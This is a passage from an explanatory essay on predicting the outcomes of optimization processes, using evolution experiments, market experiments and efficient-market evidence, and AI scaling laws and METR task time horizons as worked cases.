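In all 12 populations, fitness rose quickly at first and then more and more slowly. After 50,000 generations, the bacteria grew on average about 70 per cent faster than the ancestor when the two competed. In 2013 Lenski's group fitted a simple curve to the first 20,000 generations, and it predicted the next 30,000 well. The curve predicts how fit the bacteria will become without predicting which mutations will occur. The populations often acquired mutations in the same genes, but seldom the same mutation.

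The medium also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population became the first of the 12 to grow on it. Zachary Blount, working with Lenski, restarted that population from frozen samples of different ages, and citrate use evolved again only from samples taken after generation 20,000. Some earlier mutation had apparently made it more likely. In 2016 Scott Minnich's group, using conditions that directly favored citrate use, obtained 46 such mutants, some within 12 generations. The change is therefore rare under Lenski's conditions but not for *E. coli* in general, so a forecast about it has to state the conditions.

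Newer studies have found the same mixture. Kai Tong, William Ratcliff and colleagues (2025) selected ten populations of yeast for growing in ever larger clusters. Within 50 days, all ten had evolved cells with four sets of chromosomes instead of two, and these cells persisted for the next 950 days. Such cells are larger and form larger clusters. Patrik Nosil and colleagues (2024) followed ten wild populations of stick insects for at least a decade each. In every population, striped insects became more common after years when they were scarce and less common after years when they were plentiful. Nosil's group could predict these swings because striped and unstriped insects were both already present, whereas new forms depended on which mutations happened to arise.

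Anole lizards are a longer-running example of repeated evolution. Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico each have long-legged species that live near the ground on tree trunks, short-legged species that live on twigs, and large species that live in the crowns of trees. Genetic comparisons show that these types mostly evolved separately on each island. The repetition isn't complete, since Jamaica lacks the grass-and-bush type found on the other three islands.

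In 2005 Jason Kolbe and colleagues put one male and one female anole on each of seven tiny islands in the Bahamas, where a hurricane had wiped out the lizards. The islands had thinner perches than the anoles' old home, and over the next few years legs became shorter on all seven. But the populations whose founders had the longest legs still had the longest legs. The biologists could have predicted from the perches that legs would shorten on every island, but they also needed to know the founders' leg lengths to predict which populations would have the longest legs.

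The American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that history of this kind decides nearly everything in the long run. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he imagined replaying the tape of life from the time of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil deposit about 500 million years old. The deposit contains many strange animals, and he argued that no observer at the time could have picked out the few whose descendants would flourish. His best evidence is mass extinction. Dinosaurs had thrived for well over 100 million years, but the adaptations that made them successful didn't help most of them when an asteroid struck. If it had missed, large mammals might never have evolved.

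Gould had relied on the Burgess Shale work of Simon Conway Morris, an English palaeontologist who drew the opposite conclusion. In *Life's Solution* (2003), Conway Morris collected cases in which unrelated lineages arrived at the same design. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with a lens that focuses an image on a retina, bats and dolphins separately evolved echolocation, and South America had a sabre-toothed predator that was not a cat. Physics allows only a few good ways to form an image or find prey in the dark, so he expected evolution to find them repeatedly. He thought even something like human intelligence was close to inevitable.

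A list of convergences can't establish how predictable evolution is, because it leaves out the cases where nothing similar appeared. For example, only one living lineage has a trunk like an elephant's. Gould's argument can err in the opposite direction, because an observer may fail to foresee the winners out of ignorance rather than because the outcome was due to chance. The experiments support forecasts like Conway Morris's for similar starting populations under the same conditions, where useful variants are common. They offer much less support for extending those forecasts to human intelligence, which has evolved once.

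### Chance, missing variants and cycles

Chance changes the frequency of genes in every population, which biologists call genetic drift. A new mutation that gives its carriers 1 per cent more offspring has only about a 2 per cent chance of spreading through a large population, because its first few carriers are likely to die or leave no offspring for unrelated reasons. Drift can also outweigh small differences in fitness, especially in small populations. Greeff and Kjellberg expect selection to remove fig wasp strategies that are 0.01 per cent worse than the best, because fig wasp populations are much larger than 5,000. By the same rule, selection in a population of 50 would not act reliably on differences below about 1 per cent.

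Selection also can't retain a variant that never appears. Wasp mothers can control the sex of each offspring by fertilizing the egg or leaving it unfertilized. Where chromosomes from the father determine sex, as in mammals, mothers have no such simple way to control it, so a forecaster should be less confident that a strongly biased sex ratio would evolve, even where selection would favor one.

Even when variants are plentiful, each step has to be an improvement, or at least not a serious loss. In the vertebrate eye, nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole, which causes a blind spot. An octopus's fibres run behind the retina, so it has no blind spot. Rerouting the fibres in a vertebrate would probably take many changes, and an animal with only some of them would see worse. The vertebrate eye is at a local optimum, so a forecaster who expected the best possible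 eye would be wrong about this detail.

Selection sometimes has no resting point. *Optimization* points out that one gene variant can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first, and that it makes no sense to call this cycle optimization. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively found something like this in the side-blotched lizards of California. Orange-throated males seize territory from blue-throated males. Blue-throated males successfully guard their mates against yellow-throated males, which look like females and mate by stealth. Yellow-throated males succeed against orange-throated males, whose territories are too large to guard. Each type became common in turn over about six years. A biologist who knows all three contests can forecast which colour will increase next, but cannot forecast a lasting winner.

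### The dispute over adaptationism

Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin accused their colleagues of ignoring these limits in a famous 1979 paper, *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. They said that biologists divided an organism into separate traits and invented a use for each. When one explanation failed, they argued, its author would propose another without considering that the trait might have no use. The spandrels of the title are the tapering spaces between the arches that support the dome of St Mark's in Venice. Putting a dome on arches always creates such spaces, but mosaics fill these so well that a visitor might think the architect had designed the spaces for them. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the human chin is a similar by-product of how two parts of the jaw grow.

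The criticism applies even to fig wasps. Greeff and Kjellberg report that a mother typically lays most of her male eggs first and then mostly female ones. When other mothers get in her way, she lays fewer eggs in total, so a larger fraction of them are male. The share of sons therefore rises with the number of mothers, even if no wasp counts her rivals. Part of what looks like a precise adjustment may be a by-product, like a spandrel.

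Alan Grafen, a biologist at Oxford, has given a careful defence of treating organisms as maximizers. In 1984 he argued that a biologist studying behaviour may reasonably ignore the details of inheritance and assume that the best available strategy will prevail. He called this the phenotypic gambit because the assumption can be wrong. Later he used Price's equation to prove a series of links between selection and maximization. If every organism already does the best it can for its fitness, selection isn't expected to change the frequency of any gene, and no available alternative could spread. The converse also holds, so these two conditions together imply that every organism is doing the best it can.

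Grafen's proofs don't show that a population will ever reach the optimum. For example, people who inherit one copy of the sickle-cell variant are better protected against malaria than those with none, but those with two copies have a serious disease. When two people with one copy each have children, on average only half of their children have one copy. In regions with malaria, selection keeps both variants in the population, but it can't give everyone the best combination.

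For a forecaster, the main question in this dispute is what he predicted before he looked. Hamilton's formula predicts a different fraction of sons for each number of mothers, so a count could contradict it, and some counts have. The shape of a chin can't contradict a story that someone constructed to fit it after seeing it. Grafen's gambit is a good starting assumption for a trait that strongly affects reproduction and varies in small heritable steps, but a poor one for a trait that may just be a by-product of another.

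### Organisms carry out adaptations

The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides call organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers", because organisms don't necessarily pursue what they were selected for. In a passage quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, they explain that selection can only spread whatever tended to work for an individual's ancestors, and can't tailor the individual's behaviour to the particular situation it is in.

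Experiments with two species of fig wasp show the difference. Researchers put several females in a fig but allowed only one to produce offspring, in one study by cutting off the others' egg-laying organs and in another by irradiating them. The fertile mother had more sons than she would have had alone. Her sons had no rivals except one another, so the extra sons were wasted. She responded to the presence of other wasps, which for her ancestors had been a reliable sign of competition.

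Human taste is the usual example. Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* notes that sugar and fat were scarce and valuable 50,000 years ago, and that people still crave them now that both are plentiful. If taste served fitness directly, someone who had eaten too many cheeseburgers would start to find lettuce delicious.

Deep Blue only carries out instructions, but it still makes sense to say that it pursues a win, because those instructions lead it to look for one even in positions that nobody has seen before. A hungry person is just as flexible about food. *Willpower, Human and Machine* explains that evolution supplied the writer's hunger, but the idea of opening the fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese was his own. We can therefore use his hunger to predict that he will find something to eat in an unfamiliar town, but the number of his descendants is a poor basis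 for predicting what he will order.

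## Worked case: markets

In a market, people buy and sell for their own reasons, and nobody has to aim at the overall result. Economists can still often predict the price of a good and how much of it will sell without tracking individual traders.

Suppose 80 buyers each want one unit of a good and 80 sellers each have one to sell. The keenest buyer would pay up to 99.5, the next 98.5, and so on down to 20.5. The cheapest seller would accept 20.5, the next 21.5, and so on up to 99.5. If P is the price and Q the number of units, two lines describe them:

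demand: P = 100 − Q

supply: P = 20 + Q.

The lines cross at a price of 60, where 40 buyers and 40 sellers are willing to trade. At a price of 70, 50 sellers would be competing for 30 buyers, so some sellers would have to lower their prices. The gains from trade are the most the buyers would have paid minus the least the sellers would have accepted. If the 40 keenest buyers buy from the 40 cheapest sellers, the gains are ½ × 80 × 40 = 1,600, and no other set of trades yields more.

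The forecast doesn't specify who trades with whom or in what order they bid. The 40 buyers and 40 sellers can pair off in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ ways, and the gains total 1,600 in each. The price of each trade determines only how the buyer and seller divide their gain.

Judging such a forecast requires a baseline. Suppose each buyer meets one seller at random, and they trade at the price halfway between his value and her cost if his value is higher. About 40 pairs will trade at an average price of 60, matching the forecast from the two lines. But some of the wrong people will trade, and the gains will average only about 1,070, or two-thirds of what is possible. Prices will be widely scattered, with a standard deviation of about 16. In this market, the right average price and quantity are therefore weak evidence of optimization. Prices that cluster around 60 and gains close to 1,600 would be better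 evidence.

### Smith's classroom markets

In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962), Vernon Smith tested such forecasts on students. Each buyer got a card with the most he could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and each seller a card with the least she could accept. Nobody saw anyone else's card. For five to ten minutes, anyone could call out an offer to buy or sell, and anyone on the other side could accept it. Economists call this a double auction. Smith then reopened the market with the same cards.

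In the first of his ten tests, 11 buyers had maximum prices ranging from $3.25 down to $0.75, and 11 sellers had minimum prices ranging from $0.75 up to $3.25. The predicted price was $2.00, with six trades.

| Trading period | Average price | Trades | Typical distance from $2.00 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $1.80 | 5 | 11.8% |
| 2 | $1.86 | 5 | 8.1% |
| 3 | $2.02 | 5 | 5.2% |
| 4 | $2.03 | 7 | 5.5% |
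| 5 | $2.03 | 6 | 3.5% |

Prices moved strongly toward the prediction in eight of the ten tests. In one test, Smith handed out new cards that raised the predicted price from about $3.13 to $3.45. The average price overshot to $3.68, then fell to $3.52 in the next period, so the market recovered from a disturbance that the traders knew little about.

The price missed the prediction in two tests. In one, every seller had the same minimum price of $3.10, so the sellers would have gained nothing at the predicted price, and they held out for about 20 cents more. When Smith later repeated the test with real money, including a small payment for each trade, the price fell to $3.10 by the third period. In the other, only sellers could call out prices. Several buyers overpaid in the first period and then refused high offers, and the average price fell to $2.12, below the predicted $2.25. It moved back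 toward the prediction once buyers could also make offers.

*Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction*, a later experimental study of markets with very unequal earnings, found that market power, the ability to move the price by holding back, also consistently pushed prices away from the prediction. Prices still converged when traders had full information about one another.

### Traders who bid at random

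Smith's students were trying to do well, but Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalls that he and Dan Gode found in the early 1990s that this mattered little. Students in his course on computerized trading had written programs to trade against one another, and they wanted him to enter one too. He and Gode wrote a one-line strategy in which a seller names a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer names a random price between 0 and its value. Programs using this strategy had no memory and did not learn.

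Gode and Sunder filled a double auction with six such buyers and six such sellers. The programs captured about 99 per cent of the possible gains, almost the same share as the students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this, and found none.

They also tried programs that could trade at a loss. These picked any whole number from 1 to 200, whatever their cost or value, and captured at most 90 per cent of the gains (Ladley, 2012, *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*). In the market with 80 buyers and 80 sellers, the programs could do far worse. If everyone there trades, even at a loss, the total gains are zero, because the buyers' values and the sellers' costs add up to the same amount.

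Sunder explains much of the success by the rules of the auction, and a simple case shows how they work. Suppose there is one unit for sale. One buyer values it at 1, and a large crowd of others value it at β, which is less than 1. If a lottery decided who got it, somebody in the crowd would almost certainly win, and the share of the possible gains captured would be about β. Now suppose everyone names a random price up to his own value, and the highest bidder gets the unit. In a large crowd, the best bid will be just below β. The keen buyer beats it with probability 1 − β, so the expected share is

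(1 − β) × 1 + β × β = 1 − β(1 − β).

This is lowest, at 75 per cent, when β is one half. If the crowd hardly wants the unit, it rarely wins, and if it wants the unit almost as much as the keen buyer does, little is lost when it wins. By Sunder's calculations, the minimum rises to 81 per cent if sellers also name random prices and everyone can keep trying. If the auction stops after one round, the minimum is only 50 per cent.

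Critics replied that Gode and Sunder had credited the market's rules with something the traders did. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, point out that an auctioneer can stop people from spending money they don't have, but can't stop them from paying more than a good is worth to them, because he doesn't know how much they value it. A trader who refuses to trade at a loss is therefore showing a weak form of rationality. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* likewise concludes that Gode and Sunder's programs are more rational than people had believed, since they never trade at a loss.

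Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that the random traders' prices converge. They imagine a grain exchange where one contract sells for $624, the next for $371 and a later one for $736, day after day, and nobody would say that such a market had found its price. In their comparison, the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for random traders, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for a program that learned from earlier bids which offers people were likely to accept.

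In the example at the start of this section, supply and demand mirror each other, so random trading alone puts the average price at 60. Cliff and Bruten showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that when supply and demand are not symmetrical, the average can differ considerably from the predicted price.

Both the rules and the traders contribute to the optimizing. The gains from trade shrink if traders will accept losses under the same rules, or if the same traders can no longer bid repeatedly. The rules narrow the outcomes somewhat even when traders plan nothing. Forecasting that a double auction will capture most of the gains requires knowing little about the traders except that they refuse to trade at a loss. Forecasting that prices will settle also requires knowing that the traders learn. Real people may not meet even these standards. *ZIMI2* (2021), the programme of a conference on such models,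 includes an analysis of many classroom auctions. In that analysis, a mixture of 70 per cent learners and 30 per cent traders who would accept losses fitted the data better than learners or random traders alone.

### Selection among firms

Economists often predict what firms will do by assuming that they maximize profit, although managers rarely know enough to do so. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that economists could make many of the same predictions without this assumption. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has petrol can predict where people will still be driving the next day. If somebody moves the petrol to another road, the economist can predict the new pattern, even if no driver changes course.

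Alchian applied this to wages. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman truthfully says he won't change the size of his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour relative to capital now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive, and the average firm uses less labour. The forecast is about the population of firms, much as a biologist's forecast under natural selection is about the population of organisms.

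Alchian qualified this argument. To survive, a firm needs to make some profit, not the largest possible, and it only has to beat its actual competitors. Trial and error may also leave it at a local optimum. Long survival doesn't prove skill. Alchian cited a calculation by the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the first winner's lead is gone. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

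Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in 1953. He compared firms to the leaves of a tree, which grow densest where there is most sun, as if each had worked out the best position. He also compared them to an expert billiard player, who makes his shots as if he knew the equations of motion, and who wouldn't be an expert if his results weren't about the same as the equations would give. Similarly, he argued, a business that doesn't behave roughly as if it were maximizing its expected returns will lose money and disappear. He concluded that economists may assume the surviving firms maximize returns, and should judge that assumption by whether its predictions come true. *One analogy can hide another* (2009) notes that both evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximization now claim Alchian's article as their own.

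Sidney Winter, an American economist, objected in the 1960s that selection produces this result only under conditions that Friedman had not established. Firms have to keep doing whatever made them profitable, or selection can't consistently favor that behavior. Profitable firms have to grow, although some owners would rather take the money out. Some firm must also have tried the best policy. Even if all this holds, selection tests firms only under the conditions they have met. A firm with a fixed pricing rule may do as well as a true maximizer until a new tax arrives, and then respond differently. This is a serious problem for forecasters, who most often use the assumption to predict how firms will respond to a change.

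Selection may not even favour the highest expected profit. Suppose a firm reinvests everything in projects that are equally likely to gain 80 per cent or lose 50 per cent each year. Its expected return is 15 per cent, but one good year and one bad year leave it with 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 of its capital. A cautious rival that earns 3 per cent every year will almost certainly outlast it. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner proved in 1999 that in a model of this general kind, practically none of the firms that survive for long maximized profit.

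### Prices and dispersed knowledge

Smith could calculate the right price in the laboratory because he had written the cards, but in a real market nobody has all the information. Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist, argued in 1945 that this is the central economic problem. The relevant facts, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is half empty, are scattered among millions of people, and many change before anyone could report them to a planner.

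In Hayek's example, someone finds a new use for tin, or a tin mine closes. The price rises, and people who use tin use less of it or look for substitutes. Makers of the substitutes then face higher demand and adjust too. Hardly any of these people know why tin became scarcer, but the price gives them enough information to respond in the right direction.

Like everyone else, an economist doesn't know the exact supply and demand curves for tin, so he can't calculate its exact price. He can still predict that if a major mine closes unexpectedly, the price will rise and people will use less tin, though he can't name the factories that will cut back. If he needs a figure for a future price, today's market price is usually a better starting point than his own estimate, because it already reflects what people with money at stake know.

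### The forecast that nobody can easily beat the market

The efficient-market hypothesis, which Eugene Fama set out in an influential survey in 1970, applies this reasoning to shares. If everyone could tell from the news that a share now selling for 100 would be worth 110 next week, people would buy it until the price was close to 110 today. Public information should therefore give no dependable excess return. In symbols,

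E(r − r* | public information) = 0,

where r is the return on a share and r* is the normal return for an investment with the same risk. The forecast concerns what investors will fail to do. It is compatible with large and unpredictable price movements, since only news that nobody foresaw should move the price.

The evidence is mostly favourable. In 1968 Michael Jensen examined 115 American mutual funds from 1945 to 1964. After expenses, they earned about 1.1 percentage points a year less than an equally risky mix of the general market and safe bonds. S&P, which publishes share indexes, has repeatedly found in more recent scorecards that most professionally managed funds trail the market over 15 years. There are always some funds that do well, but if 1,000 funds each had an even chance of beating the market every year, about one would do so ten years running by luck.

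One exception is that a company's share price tends to keep drifting upwards for weeks after it reports surprisingly good profits, although the news is public. In 2016 David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 published patterns that had seemed to predict returns. The returns from trading on them were 26 per cent lower in the years after the original data ended, and 58 per cent lower after publication. Part of the original profit had probably been luck, and investors who read the research seem to have competed away much of the rest. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that prices can't be perfectly efficient, because if they were, nobody would earn anything by gathering information, so nobody would gather it. A test of efficiency also needs an estimate of r*, so an apparent excess return may only be a reward for some risk that the researcher left out.

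Prices can be plainly wrong even when no one can easily profit from the error. In March 2000 the technology company 3Com sold 5 per cent of its subsidiary Palm to the public and planned to give the rest to its own shareholders, about one and a half Palm shares for each 3Com share. At the end of the first day of trading, Palm shares cost $95, so a 3Com share should have been worth more than $140, but it cost about $82. To profit from the difference, an investor had to borrow Palm shares and sell them, and there were hardly any to borrow.

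Other investors correctly predict that a price will be corrected but have to close their bets before it happens. Royal Dutch and Shell were separate companies that divided the profits of one oil business 60 to 40, so Royal Dutch should have been worth one and a half times as much as Shell. In 1997 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management bet that Royal Dutch's premium over this ratio, then 8 to 10 per cent, would disappear. Losses elsewhere forced the fund to close the bet in 1998, when the premium had grown to about 22 per cent. The premium later disappeared. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny had explained in 1997 that people who correct prices usually do so with other people's money, and that their backers tend to withdraw it after a loss, just when the opportunity is greatest. Someone who forecasts that a wrong price will be corrected should therefore be much less confident about when.

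### Whose target?

A market has no preference ordering comparable to a chess player's desire to win, since buyers want low prices and sellers want high ones. Smith noticed that one can still describe the market price as minimizing the total gains that everyone would make if all who wished to trade at a given price could do so. In the market with 80 buyers and 80 sellers, this total is 1,600 at a price of 60 and 1,700 at a price of 70, where many willing sellers would find no buyer. The total is lowest at the price where supply equals demand. Smith found that the excess over this minimum predicted price changes in his experiments better than the excess of supply over demand did, so the description is useful even though none of his students was trying to minimize anything.

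The gains from trade are also an observer's measure, and they depend on who has money. Suppose a buyer who would have paid 65 loses half her income and can now pay only 32. She needs the good as much as before, but she drops out, and the market can still capture every gain that remains. Sunder acknowledges that this kind of efficiency leaves out how the gains are distributed. Predicting that the outcome will be efficient therefore doesn't tell us which of many efficient outcomes will occur, because each initial distribution of wealth can lead to a different one.

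People who don't trade are left out as well. Suppose each unit causes 20 worth of pollution damage to the neighbours. The traders will still exchange 40 units at a price of 60, as forecast, but the pollution will cost 800, leaving a net gain of 800. With 30 units, the net gain would be 900. A tax of 20 per unit would reduce trade to that level and raise the price buyers pay to 70.

### Prices that never settle

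Supply and demand don't always bring prices to rest. Herbert Scarf, an American economist, constructed a counterexample in 1960 with three goods and three people:

- Ann owns one unit of good 1 and wants goods 1 and 2 in equal amounts.
- Ben owns one unit of good 2 and wants goods 2 and 3 in equal amounts.
- Carl owns one unit of good 3 and wants goods 3 and 1 in equal amounts.

Supply equals demand for all three goods only when the three prices are equal. Suppose nobody trades until an auctioneer has found these prices, and he raises or lowers each price at a rate equal to the shortage or surplus of that good. The sum of the squared prices, p₁² + p₂² + p₃², and the product of the prices, p₁p₂p₃, then never change. If the prices start at 1, 1 and 2, the squares add up to 6 and the product is 2. Equal prices whose squares add up to 6 would each be √2, and their product would be about 2.83.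 The prices therefore never become equal and instead cycle forever.

In 2004, Christopher Anderson, Charles Plott and colleagues had people trade in versions of this economy through double auctions. Average prices circled in the direction the theory predicted. Anyone who knew what the three people wanted could have forecast the cycle, but a forecaster who assumed that markets always find a price at which supply equals demand would have been wrong.

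### Bubbles in an asset of known value

In Smith's early markets, buyers could not resell what they had bought. In 1988 Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams reported on markets where they could. In a typical session, a share paid a dividend after each of 15 trading periods. The dividend was equally likely to be 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents, an average of 24 cents, and everyone knew this. The share was therefore worth 15 × 24 cents = $3.60 at the start, 24 cents less after each dividend, and nothing at the end.

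In 14 of the 22 experiments, prices rose well above the shares' value and then crashed. Traders who had been through this before were less likely to produce a bubble, but some still did. It can make sense to pay $4 for a share worth $2 if somebody will pay $5 for it later, so predicting the price requires knowing both the share's value and what the traders expect of one another.

Duffy and Unver (2006), in *Asset price bubbles and crashes with near-zero-intelligence traders*, asked whether nearly random traders could produce the same pattern. As Ladley describes their model, each trader's offer combines a random number with an anchor, and the chance that a trader will want to buy falls steadily from one half to zero during the session. Neither feature requires anyone to plan a bubble. An observer of the laboratory markets could safely predict that a share would be worth nothing after the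 last dividend, but that was little help in predicting when the price would crash.

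## Worked case: present AI systems

In a present-day AI system, both the training process and the finished model might be optimizers. Training adjusts a network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the network scores well on a measure its developers chose. The finished model may or may not steer toward anything when people use it, so it needs a separate assessment.

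Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as coding problems, and an automatic procedure strengthens whatever led to good results.

### Forecasting a loss without forecasting a weight

Pretraining optimizes a network for low loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose the network gives "really" a probability of 0.1, then "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.2. The negative natural logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 1.61, and their average, 1.54, is the loss, also called log-perplexity. A network that gave 32,000 tokens equal probability would have a loss of 10.4.

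After each batch of text, the training software moves every weight slightly in a direction that should lower the loss. Nobody can say in advance where any one weight will end up, and two runs from different random starting points produce different weights. Their losses are still almost the same, and researchers can forecast them. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 networks with up to about 16 billion weights and fitted a formula, known as a scaling law, to the results:

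L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of weights, so the second term shrinks as the network grows.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text, so the third term shrinks as the text grows.
- 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text.

Training a network with N weights on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of computing has to choose between a larger network and more text. Hoffmann's group trained Chinchilla with about as much computing as DeepMind had used for an earlier model, Gopher, but Chinchilla had a quarter as many weights and was trained on almost five times as much text.

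| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Operations | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Loss due to limited size | 0.0521 | 0.0835 |
| Loss due to limited text | 0.2511 | 0.1632 |
| Forecast loss | 1.993 | 1.937 |

The formula predicts that Chinchilla will do better than Gopher, and Chinchilla did outperform Gopher on a wide range of tasks. But the forecasts are not accurate to three decimal places. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to data they reconstructed from the original graphs. Their constants give 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, which still predicts that Chinchilla will do better, but by less than half the original margin.

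### The acceleration of 2026

The constants apply to one combination of network type, training procedure and kind of text. A forecaster who extends a trend over calendar time also has to assume how fast developers will improve that combination and buy computers.

In November 2026, OpenAI released figures that show how badly this can go wrong. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI methods use intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, therefore wanted developers to track loss, and he published the company's own record for 13 models since GPT-3.5. After pretraining the models, OpenAI tested them on a fixed set of its own code that was not in their training data.

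METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the two trends give a ratio between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

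Extending the old trend from February to November would have predicted a fall of about 0.017. At the new rate, the fall was about 0.117, which would have taken more than five years on the old trend. The scaling formula gives no reason to expect such a jump from steady growth, because each doubling of the network and its text reduces loss by less than the one before.

The jump may be partly an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, that the test set is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the measurement produced the shape of the curve. Anthropic then released its own loss curve. Techkoll reports that METR saw a less clear acceleration there too. The two companies used different test data, so their curves are not directly comparable.

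If the acceleration is real, the next forecast depends on its cause. gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, much of the fall was catching up, so the new rate should not last. Pachocki, by contrast, expects that AI itself could help bring a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027. The two accounts lead to very different forecasts for 2027, and we can't tell from thirteen points on a graph which is right.

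Better recipes have made a large difference before. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training recipes and public collections of text from 2019 to 2025 in small experiments. Newer text cut the computing needed to reach the same performance to a twelfth, and newer network designs and training procedures cut it to a bit more than a quarter. Before starting a large run with a new recipe, a developer can repeat such small experiments and fit a new formula, which is a safer basis for a forecast than the date.

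### The same loss, different abilities

Even a correct forecast of a model's loss is little help in predicting which tasks the model will be able to do. Yudkowsky commented on OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pretraining loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, yet Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also differ little in pretraining loss, though they were released almost three years apart.

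In 2026, by contrast, loss began to fall much faster, but the two general indexes of ability that METR examined showed no matching change in trend. In December, METR's researchers hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use a long output, for example to reason before answering. If so, an index that lets models write as much as they like would reflect both this skill and skill at predicting text, while loss reflects only the second.

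Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress doesn't depend on loss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, ability at a fixed loss rose 52 per cent as fast as the ability of the best such models, with a confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov was unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' models.

Trends in ability have also broken when methods changed. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress on three of four measures of ability sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on. The blogger nostalgebraist separates the trend by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025,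 which would fit one change of method that reached the two companies at different times. Someone who mistook Anthropic's speedup for a further doubling of the whole industry's pace would overestimate future progress.

### Forecasting success from the length of a task

A time horizon is a forecast about a finished model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined the 50 per cent horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works, which is usually much less.

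METR's method has three steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to estimate the time.
2. The model attempts each task several times. METR (2026) gives a typical figure of eight attempts at each of about 230 tasks.
3. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50 per cent.

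One can write the curve as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and k determines how quickly success falls off. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 137 minutes. If k were 1, it would complete 82 per cent of half-hour tasks and 22 per cent of eight-hour tasks. The forecast doesn't mention a single command that the model will type.

The forecast also applies to a class of tasks rather than to any one of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows only that a task takes people two hours should therefore put GPT-5's chance of success at 50 per cent, but after seeing one attempt they could predict the next attempt at the same task much better.

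*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

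The predicted horizon depends heavily on how fast it doubles. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Doubling every seven months would have brought the best horizon to about 16 hours a year later, and doubling every 3.6 months to about 50. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes her forecast from that January, which had a median of 24 hours for the end of the year and a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By early March she thought this much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

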